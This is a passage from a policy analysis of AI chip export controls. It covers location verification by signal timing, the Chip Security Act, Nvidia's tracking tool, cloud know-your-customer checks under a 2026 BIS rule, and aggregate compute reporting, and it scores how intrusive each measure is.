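The remaining option uses the speed of light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200,000 km per second

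A signal travelling at 200,000 km per second covers 2,000 km in a 10-millisecond round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in straight lines and the chip needs time to reply.

A holder can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make the signal go faster than the cable allows. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little because the network may just be busy. A cautious inspector would also allow for radio links, which carry signals at nearly 300,000 km per second. That raises the maximum distance for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 km.

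Whether a 1,000 km limit is enough to rule out China depends on where the landmark server is. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Kuala Lumpur, is about 1,900 km away, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server there rules out China even on the cautious figure. The same reply to a server in Hanoi could have come from Nanning, in China, which is only a little over 300 km away. A reply within 1 millisecond would limit the distance to 100 km of fibre, which is too short to reach the border from Hanoi. Countries near China therefore need landmark servers close to the data centres they check.

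Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. Light in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. The method can usually show which country a chip is in, but it can't reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

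Satellite positioning signals don't penetrate data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer. Timing is harder to fake if the server sends a new random number each time and the chip has to sign it, because nobody can prepare the reply in advance. To fake its location, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server. Nvidia has reportedly warned that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

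The method looks cheap compared with the trade it targets. IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the world would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out, so the real cost could be lower. However, these estimates come from researchers who favour the idea, and they don't include the cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

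### Drafting for low intrusion

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, shows how a legislature might write such a measure while trying to limit its burden. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and it has since become less intrusive.

The original text of the *Chip Security Act 2025* (AGORA, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It would also have required the department to study ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function. Those methods would have led well beyond location checks, towards classifying customers' work and disabling their hardware. An August 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) extended the deadline to a year but still required location verification.

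By June 2026 the wording had changed considerably. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill on 28 June, requires exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism no longer has to be in the chip. It could be any of the following, or a combination:

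- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's approved site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, one of its subsidiaries or another entity that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable
- signal timing through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- anything else that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

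A US-headquartered company or subsidiary can use the second option only if it certifies that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This largely deals with the problem of smugglers signing false statements, at least for American companies that run their own data centres abroad.

The Secretary can also set different requirements for different regions and parties, depending on the risk of diversion. An American cloud company in Germany might have to submit a statement, while an unknown distributor in Malaysia might face inspections and signal timing. This fits the least-restrictive-means test well, because a single rule for everyone would have to be strict enough for the riskiest buyer. But the amendment does not require the Secretary to choose the least restrictive mechanism that works. The recommended mechanisms must detect smuggling effectively,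 be feasible and cost-effective, and protect American technological leadership. Those criteria do not include intrusiveness, although the Secretary must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks if the department later adds stronger mechanisms.

The registry itself is optional. The Secretary "may" keep a record of covered chips, including each chip's location and current end user. The 2025 bill gave the Secretary the same power, but allowed demands for information only from holders of export licences. The 2026 amendment allows them from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. The record would therefore be more complete, but many more companies would have to contribute to it.

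The amendment leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and chips not designed or marketed for data centres. It also does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. This spares American owners, but a smuggler could buy chips from a domestic seller and take them abroad undeclared. The omission also makes the measure nearly useless for monitoring AI development inside the country, which was the aim of the registry that the Future of Life Institute proposed.

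The same part of the amendment states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) Nor does it direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. Supporters sometimes overstate these clauses. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's reply to critics, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. On its plain wording, the clause only establishes that the Act does not order the Secretary to require them. It does not forbid the Secretary from doing so, and another clause preserves any other enforcement powers the Secretary has, so a company that wanted certainty would want an outright ban.

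The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026. *Tech* (2026), a news item that the Office of Senator Banks posted in July, describes the committee's support as significant and bipartisan. The last obstacle in the Senate was Tim Scott, the chair of its Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal reported the next day that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act in the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The version he described would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the choice of mechanisms seems to have survived. Congress had not yet passed the bill, and its final wording could still differ from the June amendment.

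### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia has started to require something similar by contract. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

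As Voltgrid News points out, Nvidia's announcement included no start date, no list of covered chips and no penalty for customers who refuse. Nvidia also did not say how many GPUs it has sold in total, so nobody can tell what share the 100,000 represent. The tool relies on signed reports, which are said to work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older controlled chips such as the H100 would need visits or some other form of signal timing.

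Fleet Intelligence may also collect more than a location check needs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as using server telemetry as well as communication delays, and some telemetry can reveal what a chip is doing. If a regulator wants to know only where chips are, a version that uses just the chip's identity and the delay would be less intrusive and might work equally well.

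### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has opposed the bill, arguing in March 2026 that its tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*.

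Foster is hardly a neutral witness. He said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. But less than three weeks later the company announced that it would make its own tracking tool mandatory for some customers, which is hard to reconcile with "infeasible". "Untested" is a better criticism, because customers have until now chosen whether to install Fleet Intelligence, and smugglers presumably chose not to. Its use on 100,000 chips shows that the software runs at scale, but not that it works against someone trying to deceive it.

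Critics also worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that location verification could give attackers a new way into the systems that rely on these chips. In August 2025, when some policymakers were suggesting kill switches, Nvidia made a related argument that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025).

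That argument is much stronger against kill switches than against signal timing. A location check can be public and open to inspection, and it needs neither access to the customer's data nor the power to stop the chip. Nellis and Martina report in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* that software experts think Nvidia could build one without weakening its products' security. Still, any added software that communicates with an outside server can contain bugs, and a central record of chip locations would attract spies. Audits avoid the software risk, so the amendment gives the Commerce Department a way to respond to this objection. But the department decides whether to use them, and a customer who prefers inspectors can't insist on them.

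The hardest objection to test concerns trust. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* quotes the SIA's warning that rushing into unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". Foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they thought American chips were monitoring them. Nellis and Martina note that China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. A measure that drove away lawful buyers could also reduce the number of chips the United States can track.

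Supporters reply that better checks could lead to more exports, because officials would have less reason to refuse a sale. The June amendment calls for the Secretary to recommend looser controls for chips that have security mechanisms, and allows a waiver if the rules place an undue burden on American competitiveness. Huawei's chips also remain well behind, which limits how many customers can leave. Neither side has offered much evidence of what buyers would do. Nvidia's new requirement may soon provide some, since neoclouds will have to decide whether to accept it. Bloomberg described the requirement and the other changes as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia probably would not have volunteered if it expected to lose many customers over tracking.

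### Scores

The table scores a registry combined with each way of checking it, from 0 (least intrusive) to 4 on each of the six scales. The scores assume that the exclusions in the June amendment apply. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and no regulator or researcher has published equivalent scores.

| Scale | With holders' statements | With audits | With signal timing |
|---|---|---|---|
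| Kind of information | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Number of people covered | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Who receives the data | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Power to stop work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New security risk | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The registry itself reveals who owns the hardware and where it is, so it scores 1 on the information scale. Audits score higher because an inspector in a data centre may notice how the machines are connected or how busy they are. Signal timing involves whoever runs the landmark servers and adds software that could remain on the chip after the rule ends.

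Holders' statements are no more intrusive than audits or signal timing on any scale, and less intrusive on at least one. They may be adequate for a trusted company, but they would detect almost nothing for a shell company. Audits are less intrusive than signal timing on some scales and more intrusive on others. With equal weights, audits total 8 and signal timing totals 10, so audits are less intrusive overall. This holds unless the kind of information counts more than three times as much as each of the other scales.

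Risk reduction is harder to score. Coverage excludes chips that smugglers buy inside the United States, chips already in China and, for some kinds of signal timing, older chip models. The chance of detection could be high for a shipment of 10,000 chips and low for a handful. Response may be the weakest step, because American investigators can't seize a server in Shenzhen. They can block further sales to the distributor that lost it, but that doesn't recover the chips already smuggled. Nobody has published figures for how often any of these steps succeeds, so a single estimate would be little more than a guess.

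A registry shows only the maximum amount of computation its chips could perform. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). The chips might be used for one very large training run, thousands of small ones, a chatbot service or a climate model, and the registry entry would be the same in every case. The entry would also stay the same if all 10,000 chips were rented to a Chinese company over the internet, and the chips would still pass every audit and signal check.

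## Identity checks on cloud customers

A company that cannot legally buy advanced chips may still be able to rent them without any chip crossing a border. Customer verification directly targets these rentals, which American export law long left unrestricted. The law has restricted large rentals since 19 November 2026, and operators can't tell whether the restriction applies without checking their customers.

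### What the provider checks

A check usually starts with a form on which a company that wants to rent chips gives its registered name, address, registration number and payment details, and the names of the people who own and run it. The provider may also ask what the chips are for, and it can see the IP addresses the customer logs in from.

The provider then compares these answers with sources that the customer doesn't control. It can look the company up in a national business register, ask for a director's passport, and see whether payments come from an account in the company's name. It also searches for the names on government lists, such as the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters need a US licence to supply with controlled goods. A person has to follow up on any mismatch, because many honest companies pay from a parent company's bank account or log in from abroad.

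Ownership is harder to establish. Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks for 1,000 chips. A holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 60 per cent of it, and a company in Shenzhen owns 80 per cent of the holding company. The Shenzhen company controls the Singapore company through the holding company, even though its indirect stake is only 48 per cent (80 per cent of 60 per cent). A provider that stopped at the first owner would see only a Cayman company with no obvious link to China. Many registers don't publish the full chain, so the provider has to rely on documents from the customer.

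The provider normally keeps the file from a customer's identity check. A government sees it only if officials ask for it in an investigation, or if a rule requires the provider to report its customers or apply for a licence to serve them.

A provider would refuse any customer that won't identify its owners, or that the provider lacks a required licence to serve. The simplest reason for refusal is that the customer is on a government list. After the United States blacklisted seven Southeast Asian firms in November 2026, Malaysia advised its data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

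### Lighter and heavier versions

How intrusive identity checks are depends first on the size of the customers they cover. A rule for large customers might affect a few hundred companies, while a rule for all customers would require even a student renting one chip for an afternoon to show a passport.

A rule can also cover only foreigners. This still burdens domestic customers, who have to show that they are exempt because a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The exemption also gives a foreign buyer a good reason to set up a domestic company.

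Providers can keep the identity records or give them to the government. If they keep them, each provider knows only its own customers. A government that collects the records can notice when one company rents from several providers, but it also creates a database that someone could steal or misuse.

Four combinations cover most of the range:

- large customers of any nationality, with the provider keeping the records
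- large customers of any nationality, with the records going to the government
- foreign customers of any size, with the provider keeping the records
- all customers, with the records going to the government

### The 2023 proposal and the 2024 rule

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an early and detailed case for these checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government to require the checks only for customers using enough compute to develop the most advanced models, with a threshold that officials would adjust over time. Providers would report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim thought this could be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit or cut off a customer's compute at any time, which an exporter can't do with a chip it has already shipped.

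The Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. American cloud providers would have had to set up "customer identification programs" covering accounts of any size, and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would have collected each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, along with the IP addresses used to access the account. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) introduces an analysis of the proposal written by Tim Fist, a fellow at CNAS.

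The providers would have kept those files and told Commerce how their programmes worked. They would have sent Commerce details about a particular customer mainly when a foreigner trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and that report would have been due within 15 days.

The proposal would also have let Commerce order providers to restrict or refuse service to a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or to all customers in a country where such activity was common. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and the restriction would have expired after 365 days unless Commerce extended it. The expiry date would have made a restriction easier to reverse, but the 180-day compliance period would have given a customer time to finish a training run.

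Commerce does not appear to have finalized the proposal, which rested on two executive orders, one from 2021 about foreign hackers' use of American cloud services and one from 2023 about AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on training. The 2021 order, which he had signed himself, could still support identity checks, but the government has since turned to export law instead.

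### The rule of November 2026

In 2009 BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. This left a large gap in export law, because a data centre in Malaysia could rent chips to a company in Beijing that would have needed a licence to import them.

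The new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with physical shipments, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. ("Super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for artificial intelligence.) It does this by regulating the chips rather than the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that gives "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides each application case by case.

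Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chip speed that the rule adds up across all the chips involved. The chips can be in one data centre or in several, if a network lets the sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

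The rule also covers changes of use or user, because export law can count a chip as "transferred" even if it stays in the same building. An operator that lawfully bought chips to serve European customers may need a licence when it starts renting them to a Chinese customer. This applies even if the operator took no part in the original export, or if someone has since built the chips into a foreign-made server.

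Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November) to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, so operators may have to investigate past customers too.

### How many chips the threshold allows

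To find a chip's TPP, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia lists the H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The law firm Pillsbury describes a US export licensing policy that covers chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X and sets a ceiling of 21,000 TPP per chip. It would take at least 572 chips below that ceiling to exceed the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so the figure of 760 H200s is plausible. Nvidia's newer B200 runs at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 36,000 TPP. Only 334 of them, which would fill 42 eight-chip servers, would exceed the threshold.

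This is a small cluster by current standards. A cluster at the threshold has a peak speed of 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. If the customer achieved 40 per cent of that, it would need almost 13 months to perform the roughly 10²⁵ FLOP used to train a model like GPT-4, or about half as long with 8-bit arithmetic. The rule covers many rentals that are too small for a leading developer's largest training runs. That gives regulators a margin of safety, but it also covers companies that are fine-tuning modest models or running a busy chatbot.

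Suppose an operator in Johor rents 400 B200s to a Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The chips total 14,400,000 TPP, which reaches the threshold, so the rule applies. It would still apply if half the work moved to a linked site in Thailand. If the sites were not linked, each would supply 7,200,000 TPP, and neither would reach the threshold.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is less clear about how to count several Chinese customers at one site. Its summary refers to compute for "companies", but its more detailed explanation refers to "an entity". If each customer counts separately, an operator could rent 300 B200s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. If they count together, the second customer would push the operator over the limit. BIS is accepting comments until 19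 January 2027 and could settle the point.

### Why operators have to trace parent companies

In the Johor example, the customer has a Singapore address, Singapore directors and perhaps a Singapore bank account. None of that matters under the rule if the customer's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou. The operator has to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent, and BIS expects "robust due diligence" that covers direct and indirect ownership or control.

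An operator can't easily avoid the duty by not asking about its customers. "Knowledge" in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when someone deliberately ignores warning signs. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that sells capacity to a reseller needs to know something about the reseller's customers.

Chip sellers also need to establish who owns a buyer in five countries that BIS regards as having a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipping advanced chips there now requires a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This exemption depends on monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

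### Checks by buyers in China

BIS had already begun relying on customer checks in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China. It had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but it now considers each application individually. To get a licence, the recipient must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). BIS also capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and required an outside laboratory to test every shipment.

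The checking condition relies heavily on trust in the recipient. Fist explained in 2024 that Commerce had banned high-end chip sales to China outright because it was difficult to find out who was using them there. Under the January rule, the company receiving the chips must solve that problem. That company may have little incentive to turn away business, and American investigators would struggle to check its customer files. The volume cap and the laboratory tests apply before the chips leave American control, so BIS can enforce them much more easily.

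### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would take a more direct approach by letting the Commerce Department control remote access to American technology in the same way it controls exports. The House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law.

The Act would still add to the November rule, which applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip abroad. If an American cloud company buys a chip, runs it in Virginia and rents it to a company in Shanghai, the rule seems not to apply because the chip has never left the country. The same rental from Johor would need a licence. The Act could close that gap. It would also give BIS a stronger legal basis than a rule that partly reverses the agency's own advice.

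### Evidence from actual rentals

Public tender documents provide some of the clearest evidence that Chinese buyers use restricted chips remotely. In August 2024 Reuters reviewed more than 50 of them and found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to A100 and H100 chips through an intermediary. An order that small would be far below the November threshold, wherever the chips were. Missing such orders would be a serious weakness if the goal were to deny China all use of the chips, but it matters much less if the goal is to prevent large training runs.

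A much larger case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented out computing power. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). The department also listed five Megaspeed affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that one of these affiliates, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

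If that report is right, a registry entry placing those chips in Malaysia with a Malaysian company could have been entirely accurate. A basic identity check by the building's owner might also have found nothing wrong, because its tenant was Speedmatrix. The owner would have learned of Alibaba only by asking who Speedmatrix was working for, and the answer would have had to come from Speedmatrix. It therefore matters that the November rule covers indirect access and compute provided "for" a Chinese company, as well as direct rentals.

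US officials have not proved their suspicions in court. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted restricted chips and says it will contest the listing (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Megaspeed said it was investigating whether it had complied with export controls, according to *Megaspeed* (The New Indian Express, 2026), which describes the company's business network as opaque.

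The case also shows how slowly a government can respond. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American authorities opened their investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The listing came about 17 months later, and it only restricts further supplies of controlled technology. Cutting off the firms' existing machines depends on the data centres that house them, so Malaysia's advice to its operators may matter more in the short term.

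### How much risk the checks remove

Verification makes violations easier to stop once they are detected. A provider that identifies a prohibited customer can almost always stop the work by closing the account, which takes minutes, whereas American investigators can't recover a chip from Shenzhen.

Identifying the customer is the difficult part. Fist pointed out that anyone rich enough to pay for a frontier training run can also afford false documents, shell companies and disguised internet addresses. But a shell company leaves more traces when it rents chips than when it buys them, because a renter has to keep paying and logging in for months, while a smuggler can disappear after one delivery. The provider can therefore repeat its checks, and it has time to notice, for example, that a supposed logistics firm in Kuala Lumpur is using 2,000 GPUs around the clock. Nobody seems to have measured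 how often providers catch such customers.

Coverage is also incomplete. The November rule does not reach a Chinese cloud company that runs Huawei's chips, and an operator using smuggled chips is unlikely to apply for a licence. BIS's main threat to a foreign operator is to cut off its future supply, which is a much stronger threat to a company that wants to buy Nvidia's next generation than to one that already has the chips it needs. A customer can also stay under the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators. That works better for serving a chatbot than for one large training run, because training needs fast connections between the chips.

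### The burden on customers and providers

Cloud providers already hold much of the information these checks require, because they need it for billing. This information can indicate what a customer is doing. Fist said that a customer with 20,000 connected H100s is "probably not hosting a fashion blog". Lu reads the US Fourth Amendment as giving such records little protection.

The argument is weaker for ownership, because a provider can bill a Singapore company accurately for years without knowing who controls its parent. But the November rule depends on ownership, so operators will have to collect new and sometimes sensitive documents.

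Small customers would suffer most from a rule without a size threshold. Suppose a full ownership check costs the provider $2,000. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 760 H200s pays about $1.1 million a month, so the check hardly matters. If a start-up spends $300 a month, the same check costs the provider more than half a year's revenue from the account. The provider might refuse such customers, as banks sometimes close accounts that are too expensive to check. Providers would probably refuse people from countries with poor business registers most often, whatever those people planned to do with the chips.

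Foreign AI developers have a different worry, which is revealing information to a competitor. Fist asked whether a French laboratory would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to record what kinds of models it was building. He was objecting to the reports on training. Names and ownership documents reveal much less, though they can still expose a start-up's investors before it has announced them.

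Providers in Southeast Asia will bear much of the cost. In *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, Wang (2026) wrote in August that remote-access controls could add to the compliance work of cloud and data-centre operators there. A large American provider already has lawyers for this work, while a small Malaysian operator may have to hire some. The threshold at least limits how many customers need a close look, because an operator can rule out those below it, provided that it also watches for groups of related accounts.

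### Scores

The table scores the four versions of customer verification on the same scales used for chip registries, from 0 (least intrusive) to 4. The scores are again judgements, and they assume that a provider refuses customers who fail the check.

| Scale | Large customers, provider keeps records | Large customers, government gets records | Foreign customers of any size, provider keeps records | All customers, government gets records |
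|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of people covered | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Who receives the data | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Power to stop work | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New security risk | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The versions that cover small customers score worse on reversibility because many of those customers are individuals, and nobody can undo the theft of a passport scan. The foreign-only version gets 3 for the number of people covered because domestic customers still have to show they are exempt.

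The version that checks only large customers and leaves the records with the provider dominates the other three, with a total score of 6. The November rule comes closest to it, but deserves a 3 for its power to stop work because providers cannot legally serve a covered customer above the threshold until BIS grants a licence.

The least intrusive version, which sends the records of large customers to the government, may not be adequate. It totals 8 on the intrusiveness scales, against 10 for checking all foreign customers and leaving the records with providers. It would rank as the more intrusive of the two only if the recipient of the data counted more than three times as much as each of the other scales. But if a company rents 300 B200s from each of five providers, each provider sees an order below the reporting threshold, and only someone with all five sets of records would see 1,500 chips.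 Sending records to the government would help only if the threshold were well below 300 chips, and a lower threshold would cover more people.

All four versions score 1 for the kind of information because they reveal who the customer is but not what it does. The November rule already makes that limit somewhat harder to keep, because it exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. A Chinese retailer might run a recommender and train a language model on the same rented chips, so its name and ownership wouldn't show whether the exemption applies. An operator that wants to use the exemption has to take the customer's word or look more closely at the work.

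## Aggregate reports of compute use

An identity check shows who is renting chips, but not how much computing they do. Providers already measure that for billing, so a government that only wants to know the total amount of computing could ask for totals without names. This would be one of the least restrictive measures available. However, "usage reporting" can mean three different duties, and two of them reveal much more.

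### Three kinds of report

Suppose a cloud provider rents 10,000 chips to an AI developer for 90 days, and the developer trains a model on them. Depending on the rule, a regulator might receive:

- a provider total, stating that all the provider's customers together used 30 million chip-hours last quarter (a chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour)
- a run report, in which the provider states that a particular customer trained a large model, and gives the customer's contact and payment details
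- a threshold notice, in which the developer states that it expects to train a model with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Only the provider total is aggregate reporting in the strict sense, because it combines the compute use of everyone who rented chips that quarter without identifying any of them. A run report identifies the customer and shows roughly how much compute it used and that it was training a model. A threshold notice contains much the same information, but it comes from the developer, which knows what it is building and can report it before the work begins.

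Heim and colleagues mention that governments could use provider totals to measure the environmental impact of AI and to see how compute is distributed. That distribution matters to programmes that give researchers access to compute.

### Calculating FLOP from a bill

The European Commission (2025) gives a simple formula for training compute in its guidelines on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence:

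FLOP = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually achieves. If each of the 10,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), the result is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The provider can work out how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's code or data. Its bill shows the number of chips and the rental period, and the manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. The Commission used the same method for an unnamed language model whose documentation gave 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, it estimated the training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

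Utilisation is harder to know than the other figures. Some providers measure how busy each chip is, but a bill shows only that the customer rented it. If utilisation could be anywhere from 30 to 50 per cent, the estimate for the 10,000 chips ranges from 2.3 × 10²⁵ to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that doesn't know which number format its customer used could also be wrong by a factor of two, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, and many chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. For totals, it would be simpler to report chip-hours for each type of chip and let the regulator convert them to FLOP.

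A developer can also estimate the compute from the model itself. For many large language models, the Commission's approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). A model with 400 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as in the example. The provider normally doesn't know either number, so the two methods can be used to check each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses this check as a way to verify what developers declare.

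Like a registry entry, a provider's total doesn't show how many jobs the chips ran. The 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be one model's training run, or the work of 1,000 customers who each rented ten chips and used 3.1 × 10²² FLOP. Each of those smaller jobs would be below even the 10²³ FLOP the Commission uses as a rough sign of a general-purpose model.

### How a total can expose a customer

Leaving out names protects customers only when there are enough of them of similar size. Suppose the provider's 30 million chip-hours break down as follows:

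| Customer | Chip-hours in the quarter | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 21.6 million | 72% |
| Developer B | 6 million | 20% |
| 300 small customers | 2.4 million | 8% |

If the government publishes the total, developer B can subtract its own 6 million. It may guess that the small customers used 2 or 3 million, which leaves 21 or 22 million for its rival, developer A. B can then use the formula to estimate that A had enough compute for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Monthly rather than quarterly totals would also help B work out when the run started and finished.

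The easiest protection is to give the exact figure only to the regulator and publish a less precise one, or only a national total. This doesn't help customers who worry about leaks or about the government itself. For them, the provider would have to make the figure less precise before sending it, by rounding, reporting only on large enough groups or adding random noise.

Rounding to the nearest 10 million chip-hours would still give a total of 30 million, but B would know only that the true figure was between 25 and 35 million. Its estimate of A's compute would widen to between about 2.4 × 10²⁵ and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This would give A some protection, but B would still know that A could have trained a very large model. The regulator would also lose some information. If the true total rose from 30 to 34 million, the rounded figure wouldn't change, even though the extra chip-hours could supply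 almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Rounding would affect national totals much less, because the errors partly cancel out. With 20 providers of this size, the national total of 600 million would typically be wrong by about 13 million, or 2 per cent.

A minimum group size would not help here if it only counted customers, since the provider has 302. The rule would also need to limit any one customer's share of a total. If the limit were half, the provider would have to withhold its figure or combine it with other providers' figures. Developer A would make up only about 7 per cent of a pooled total from ten such providers. But someone would have to collect and add up the ten figures, and the regulator could no longer tell which provider had grown.

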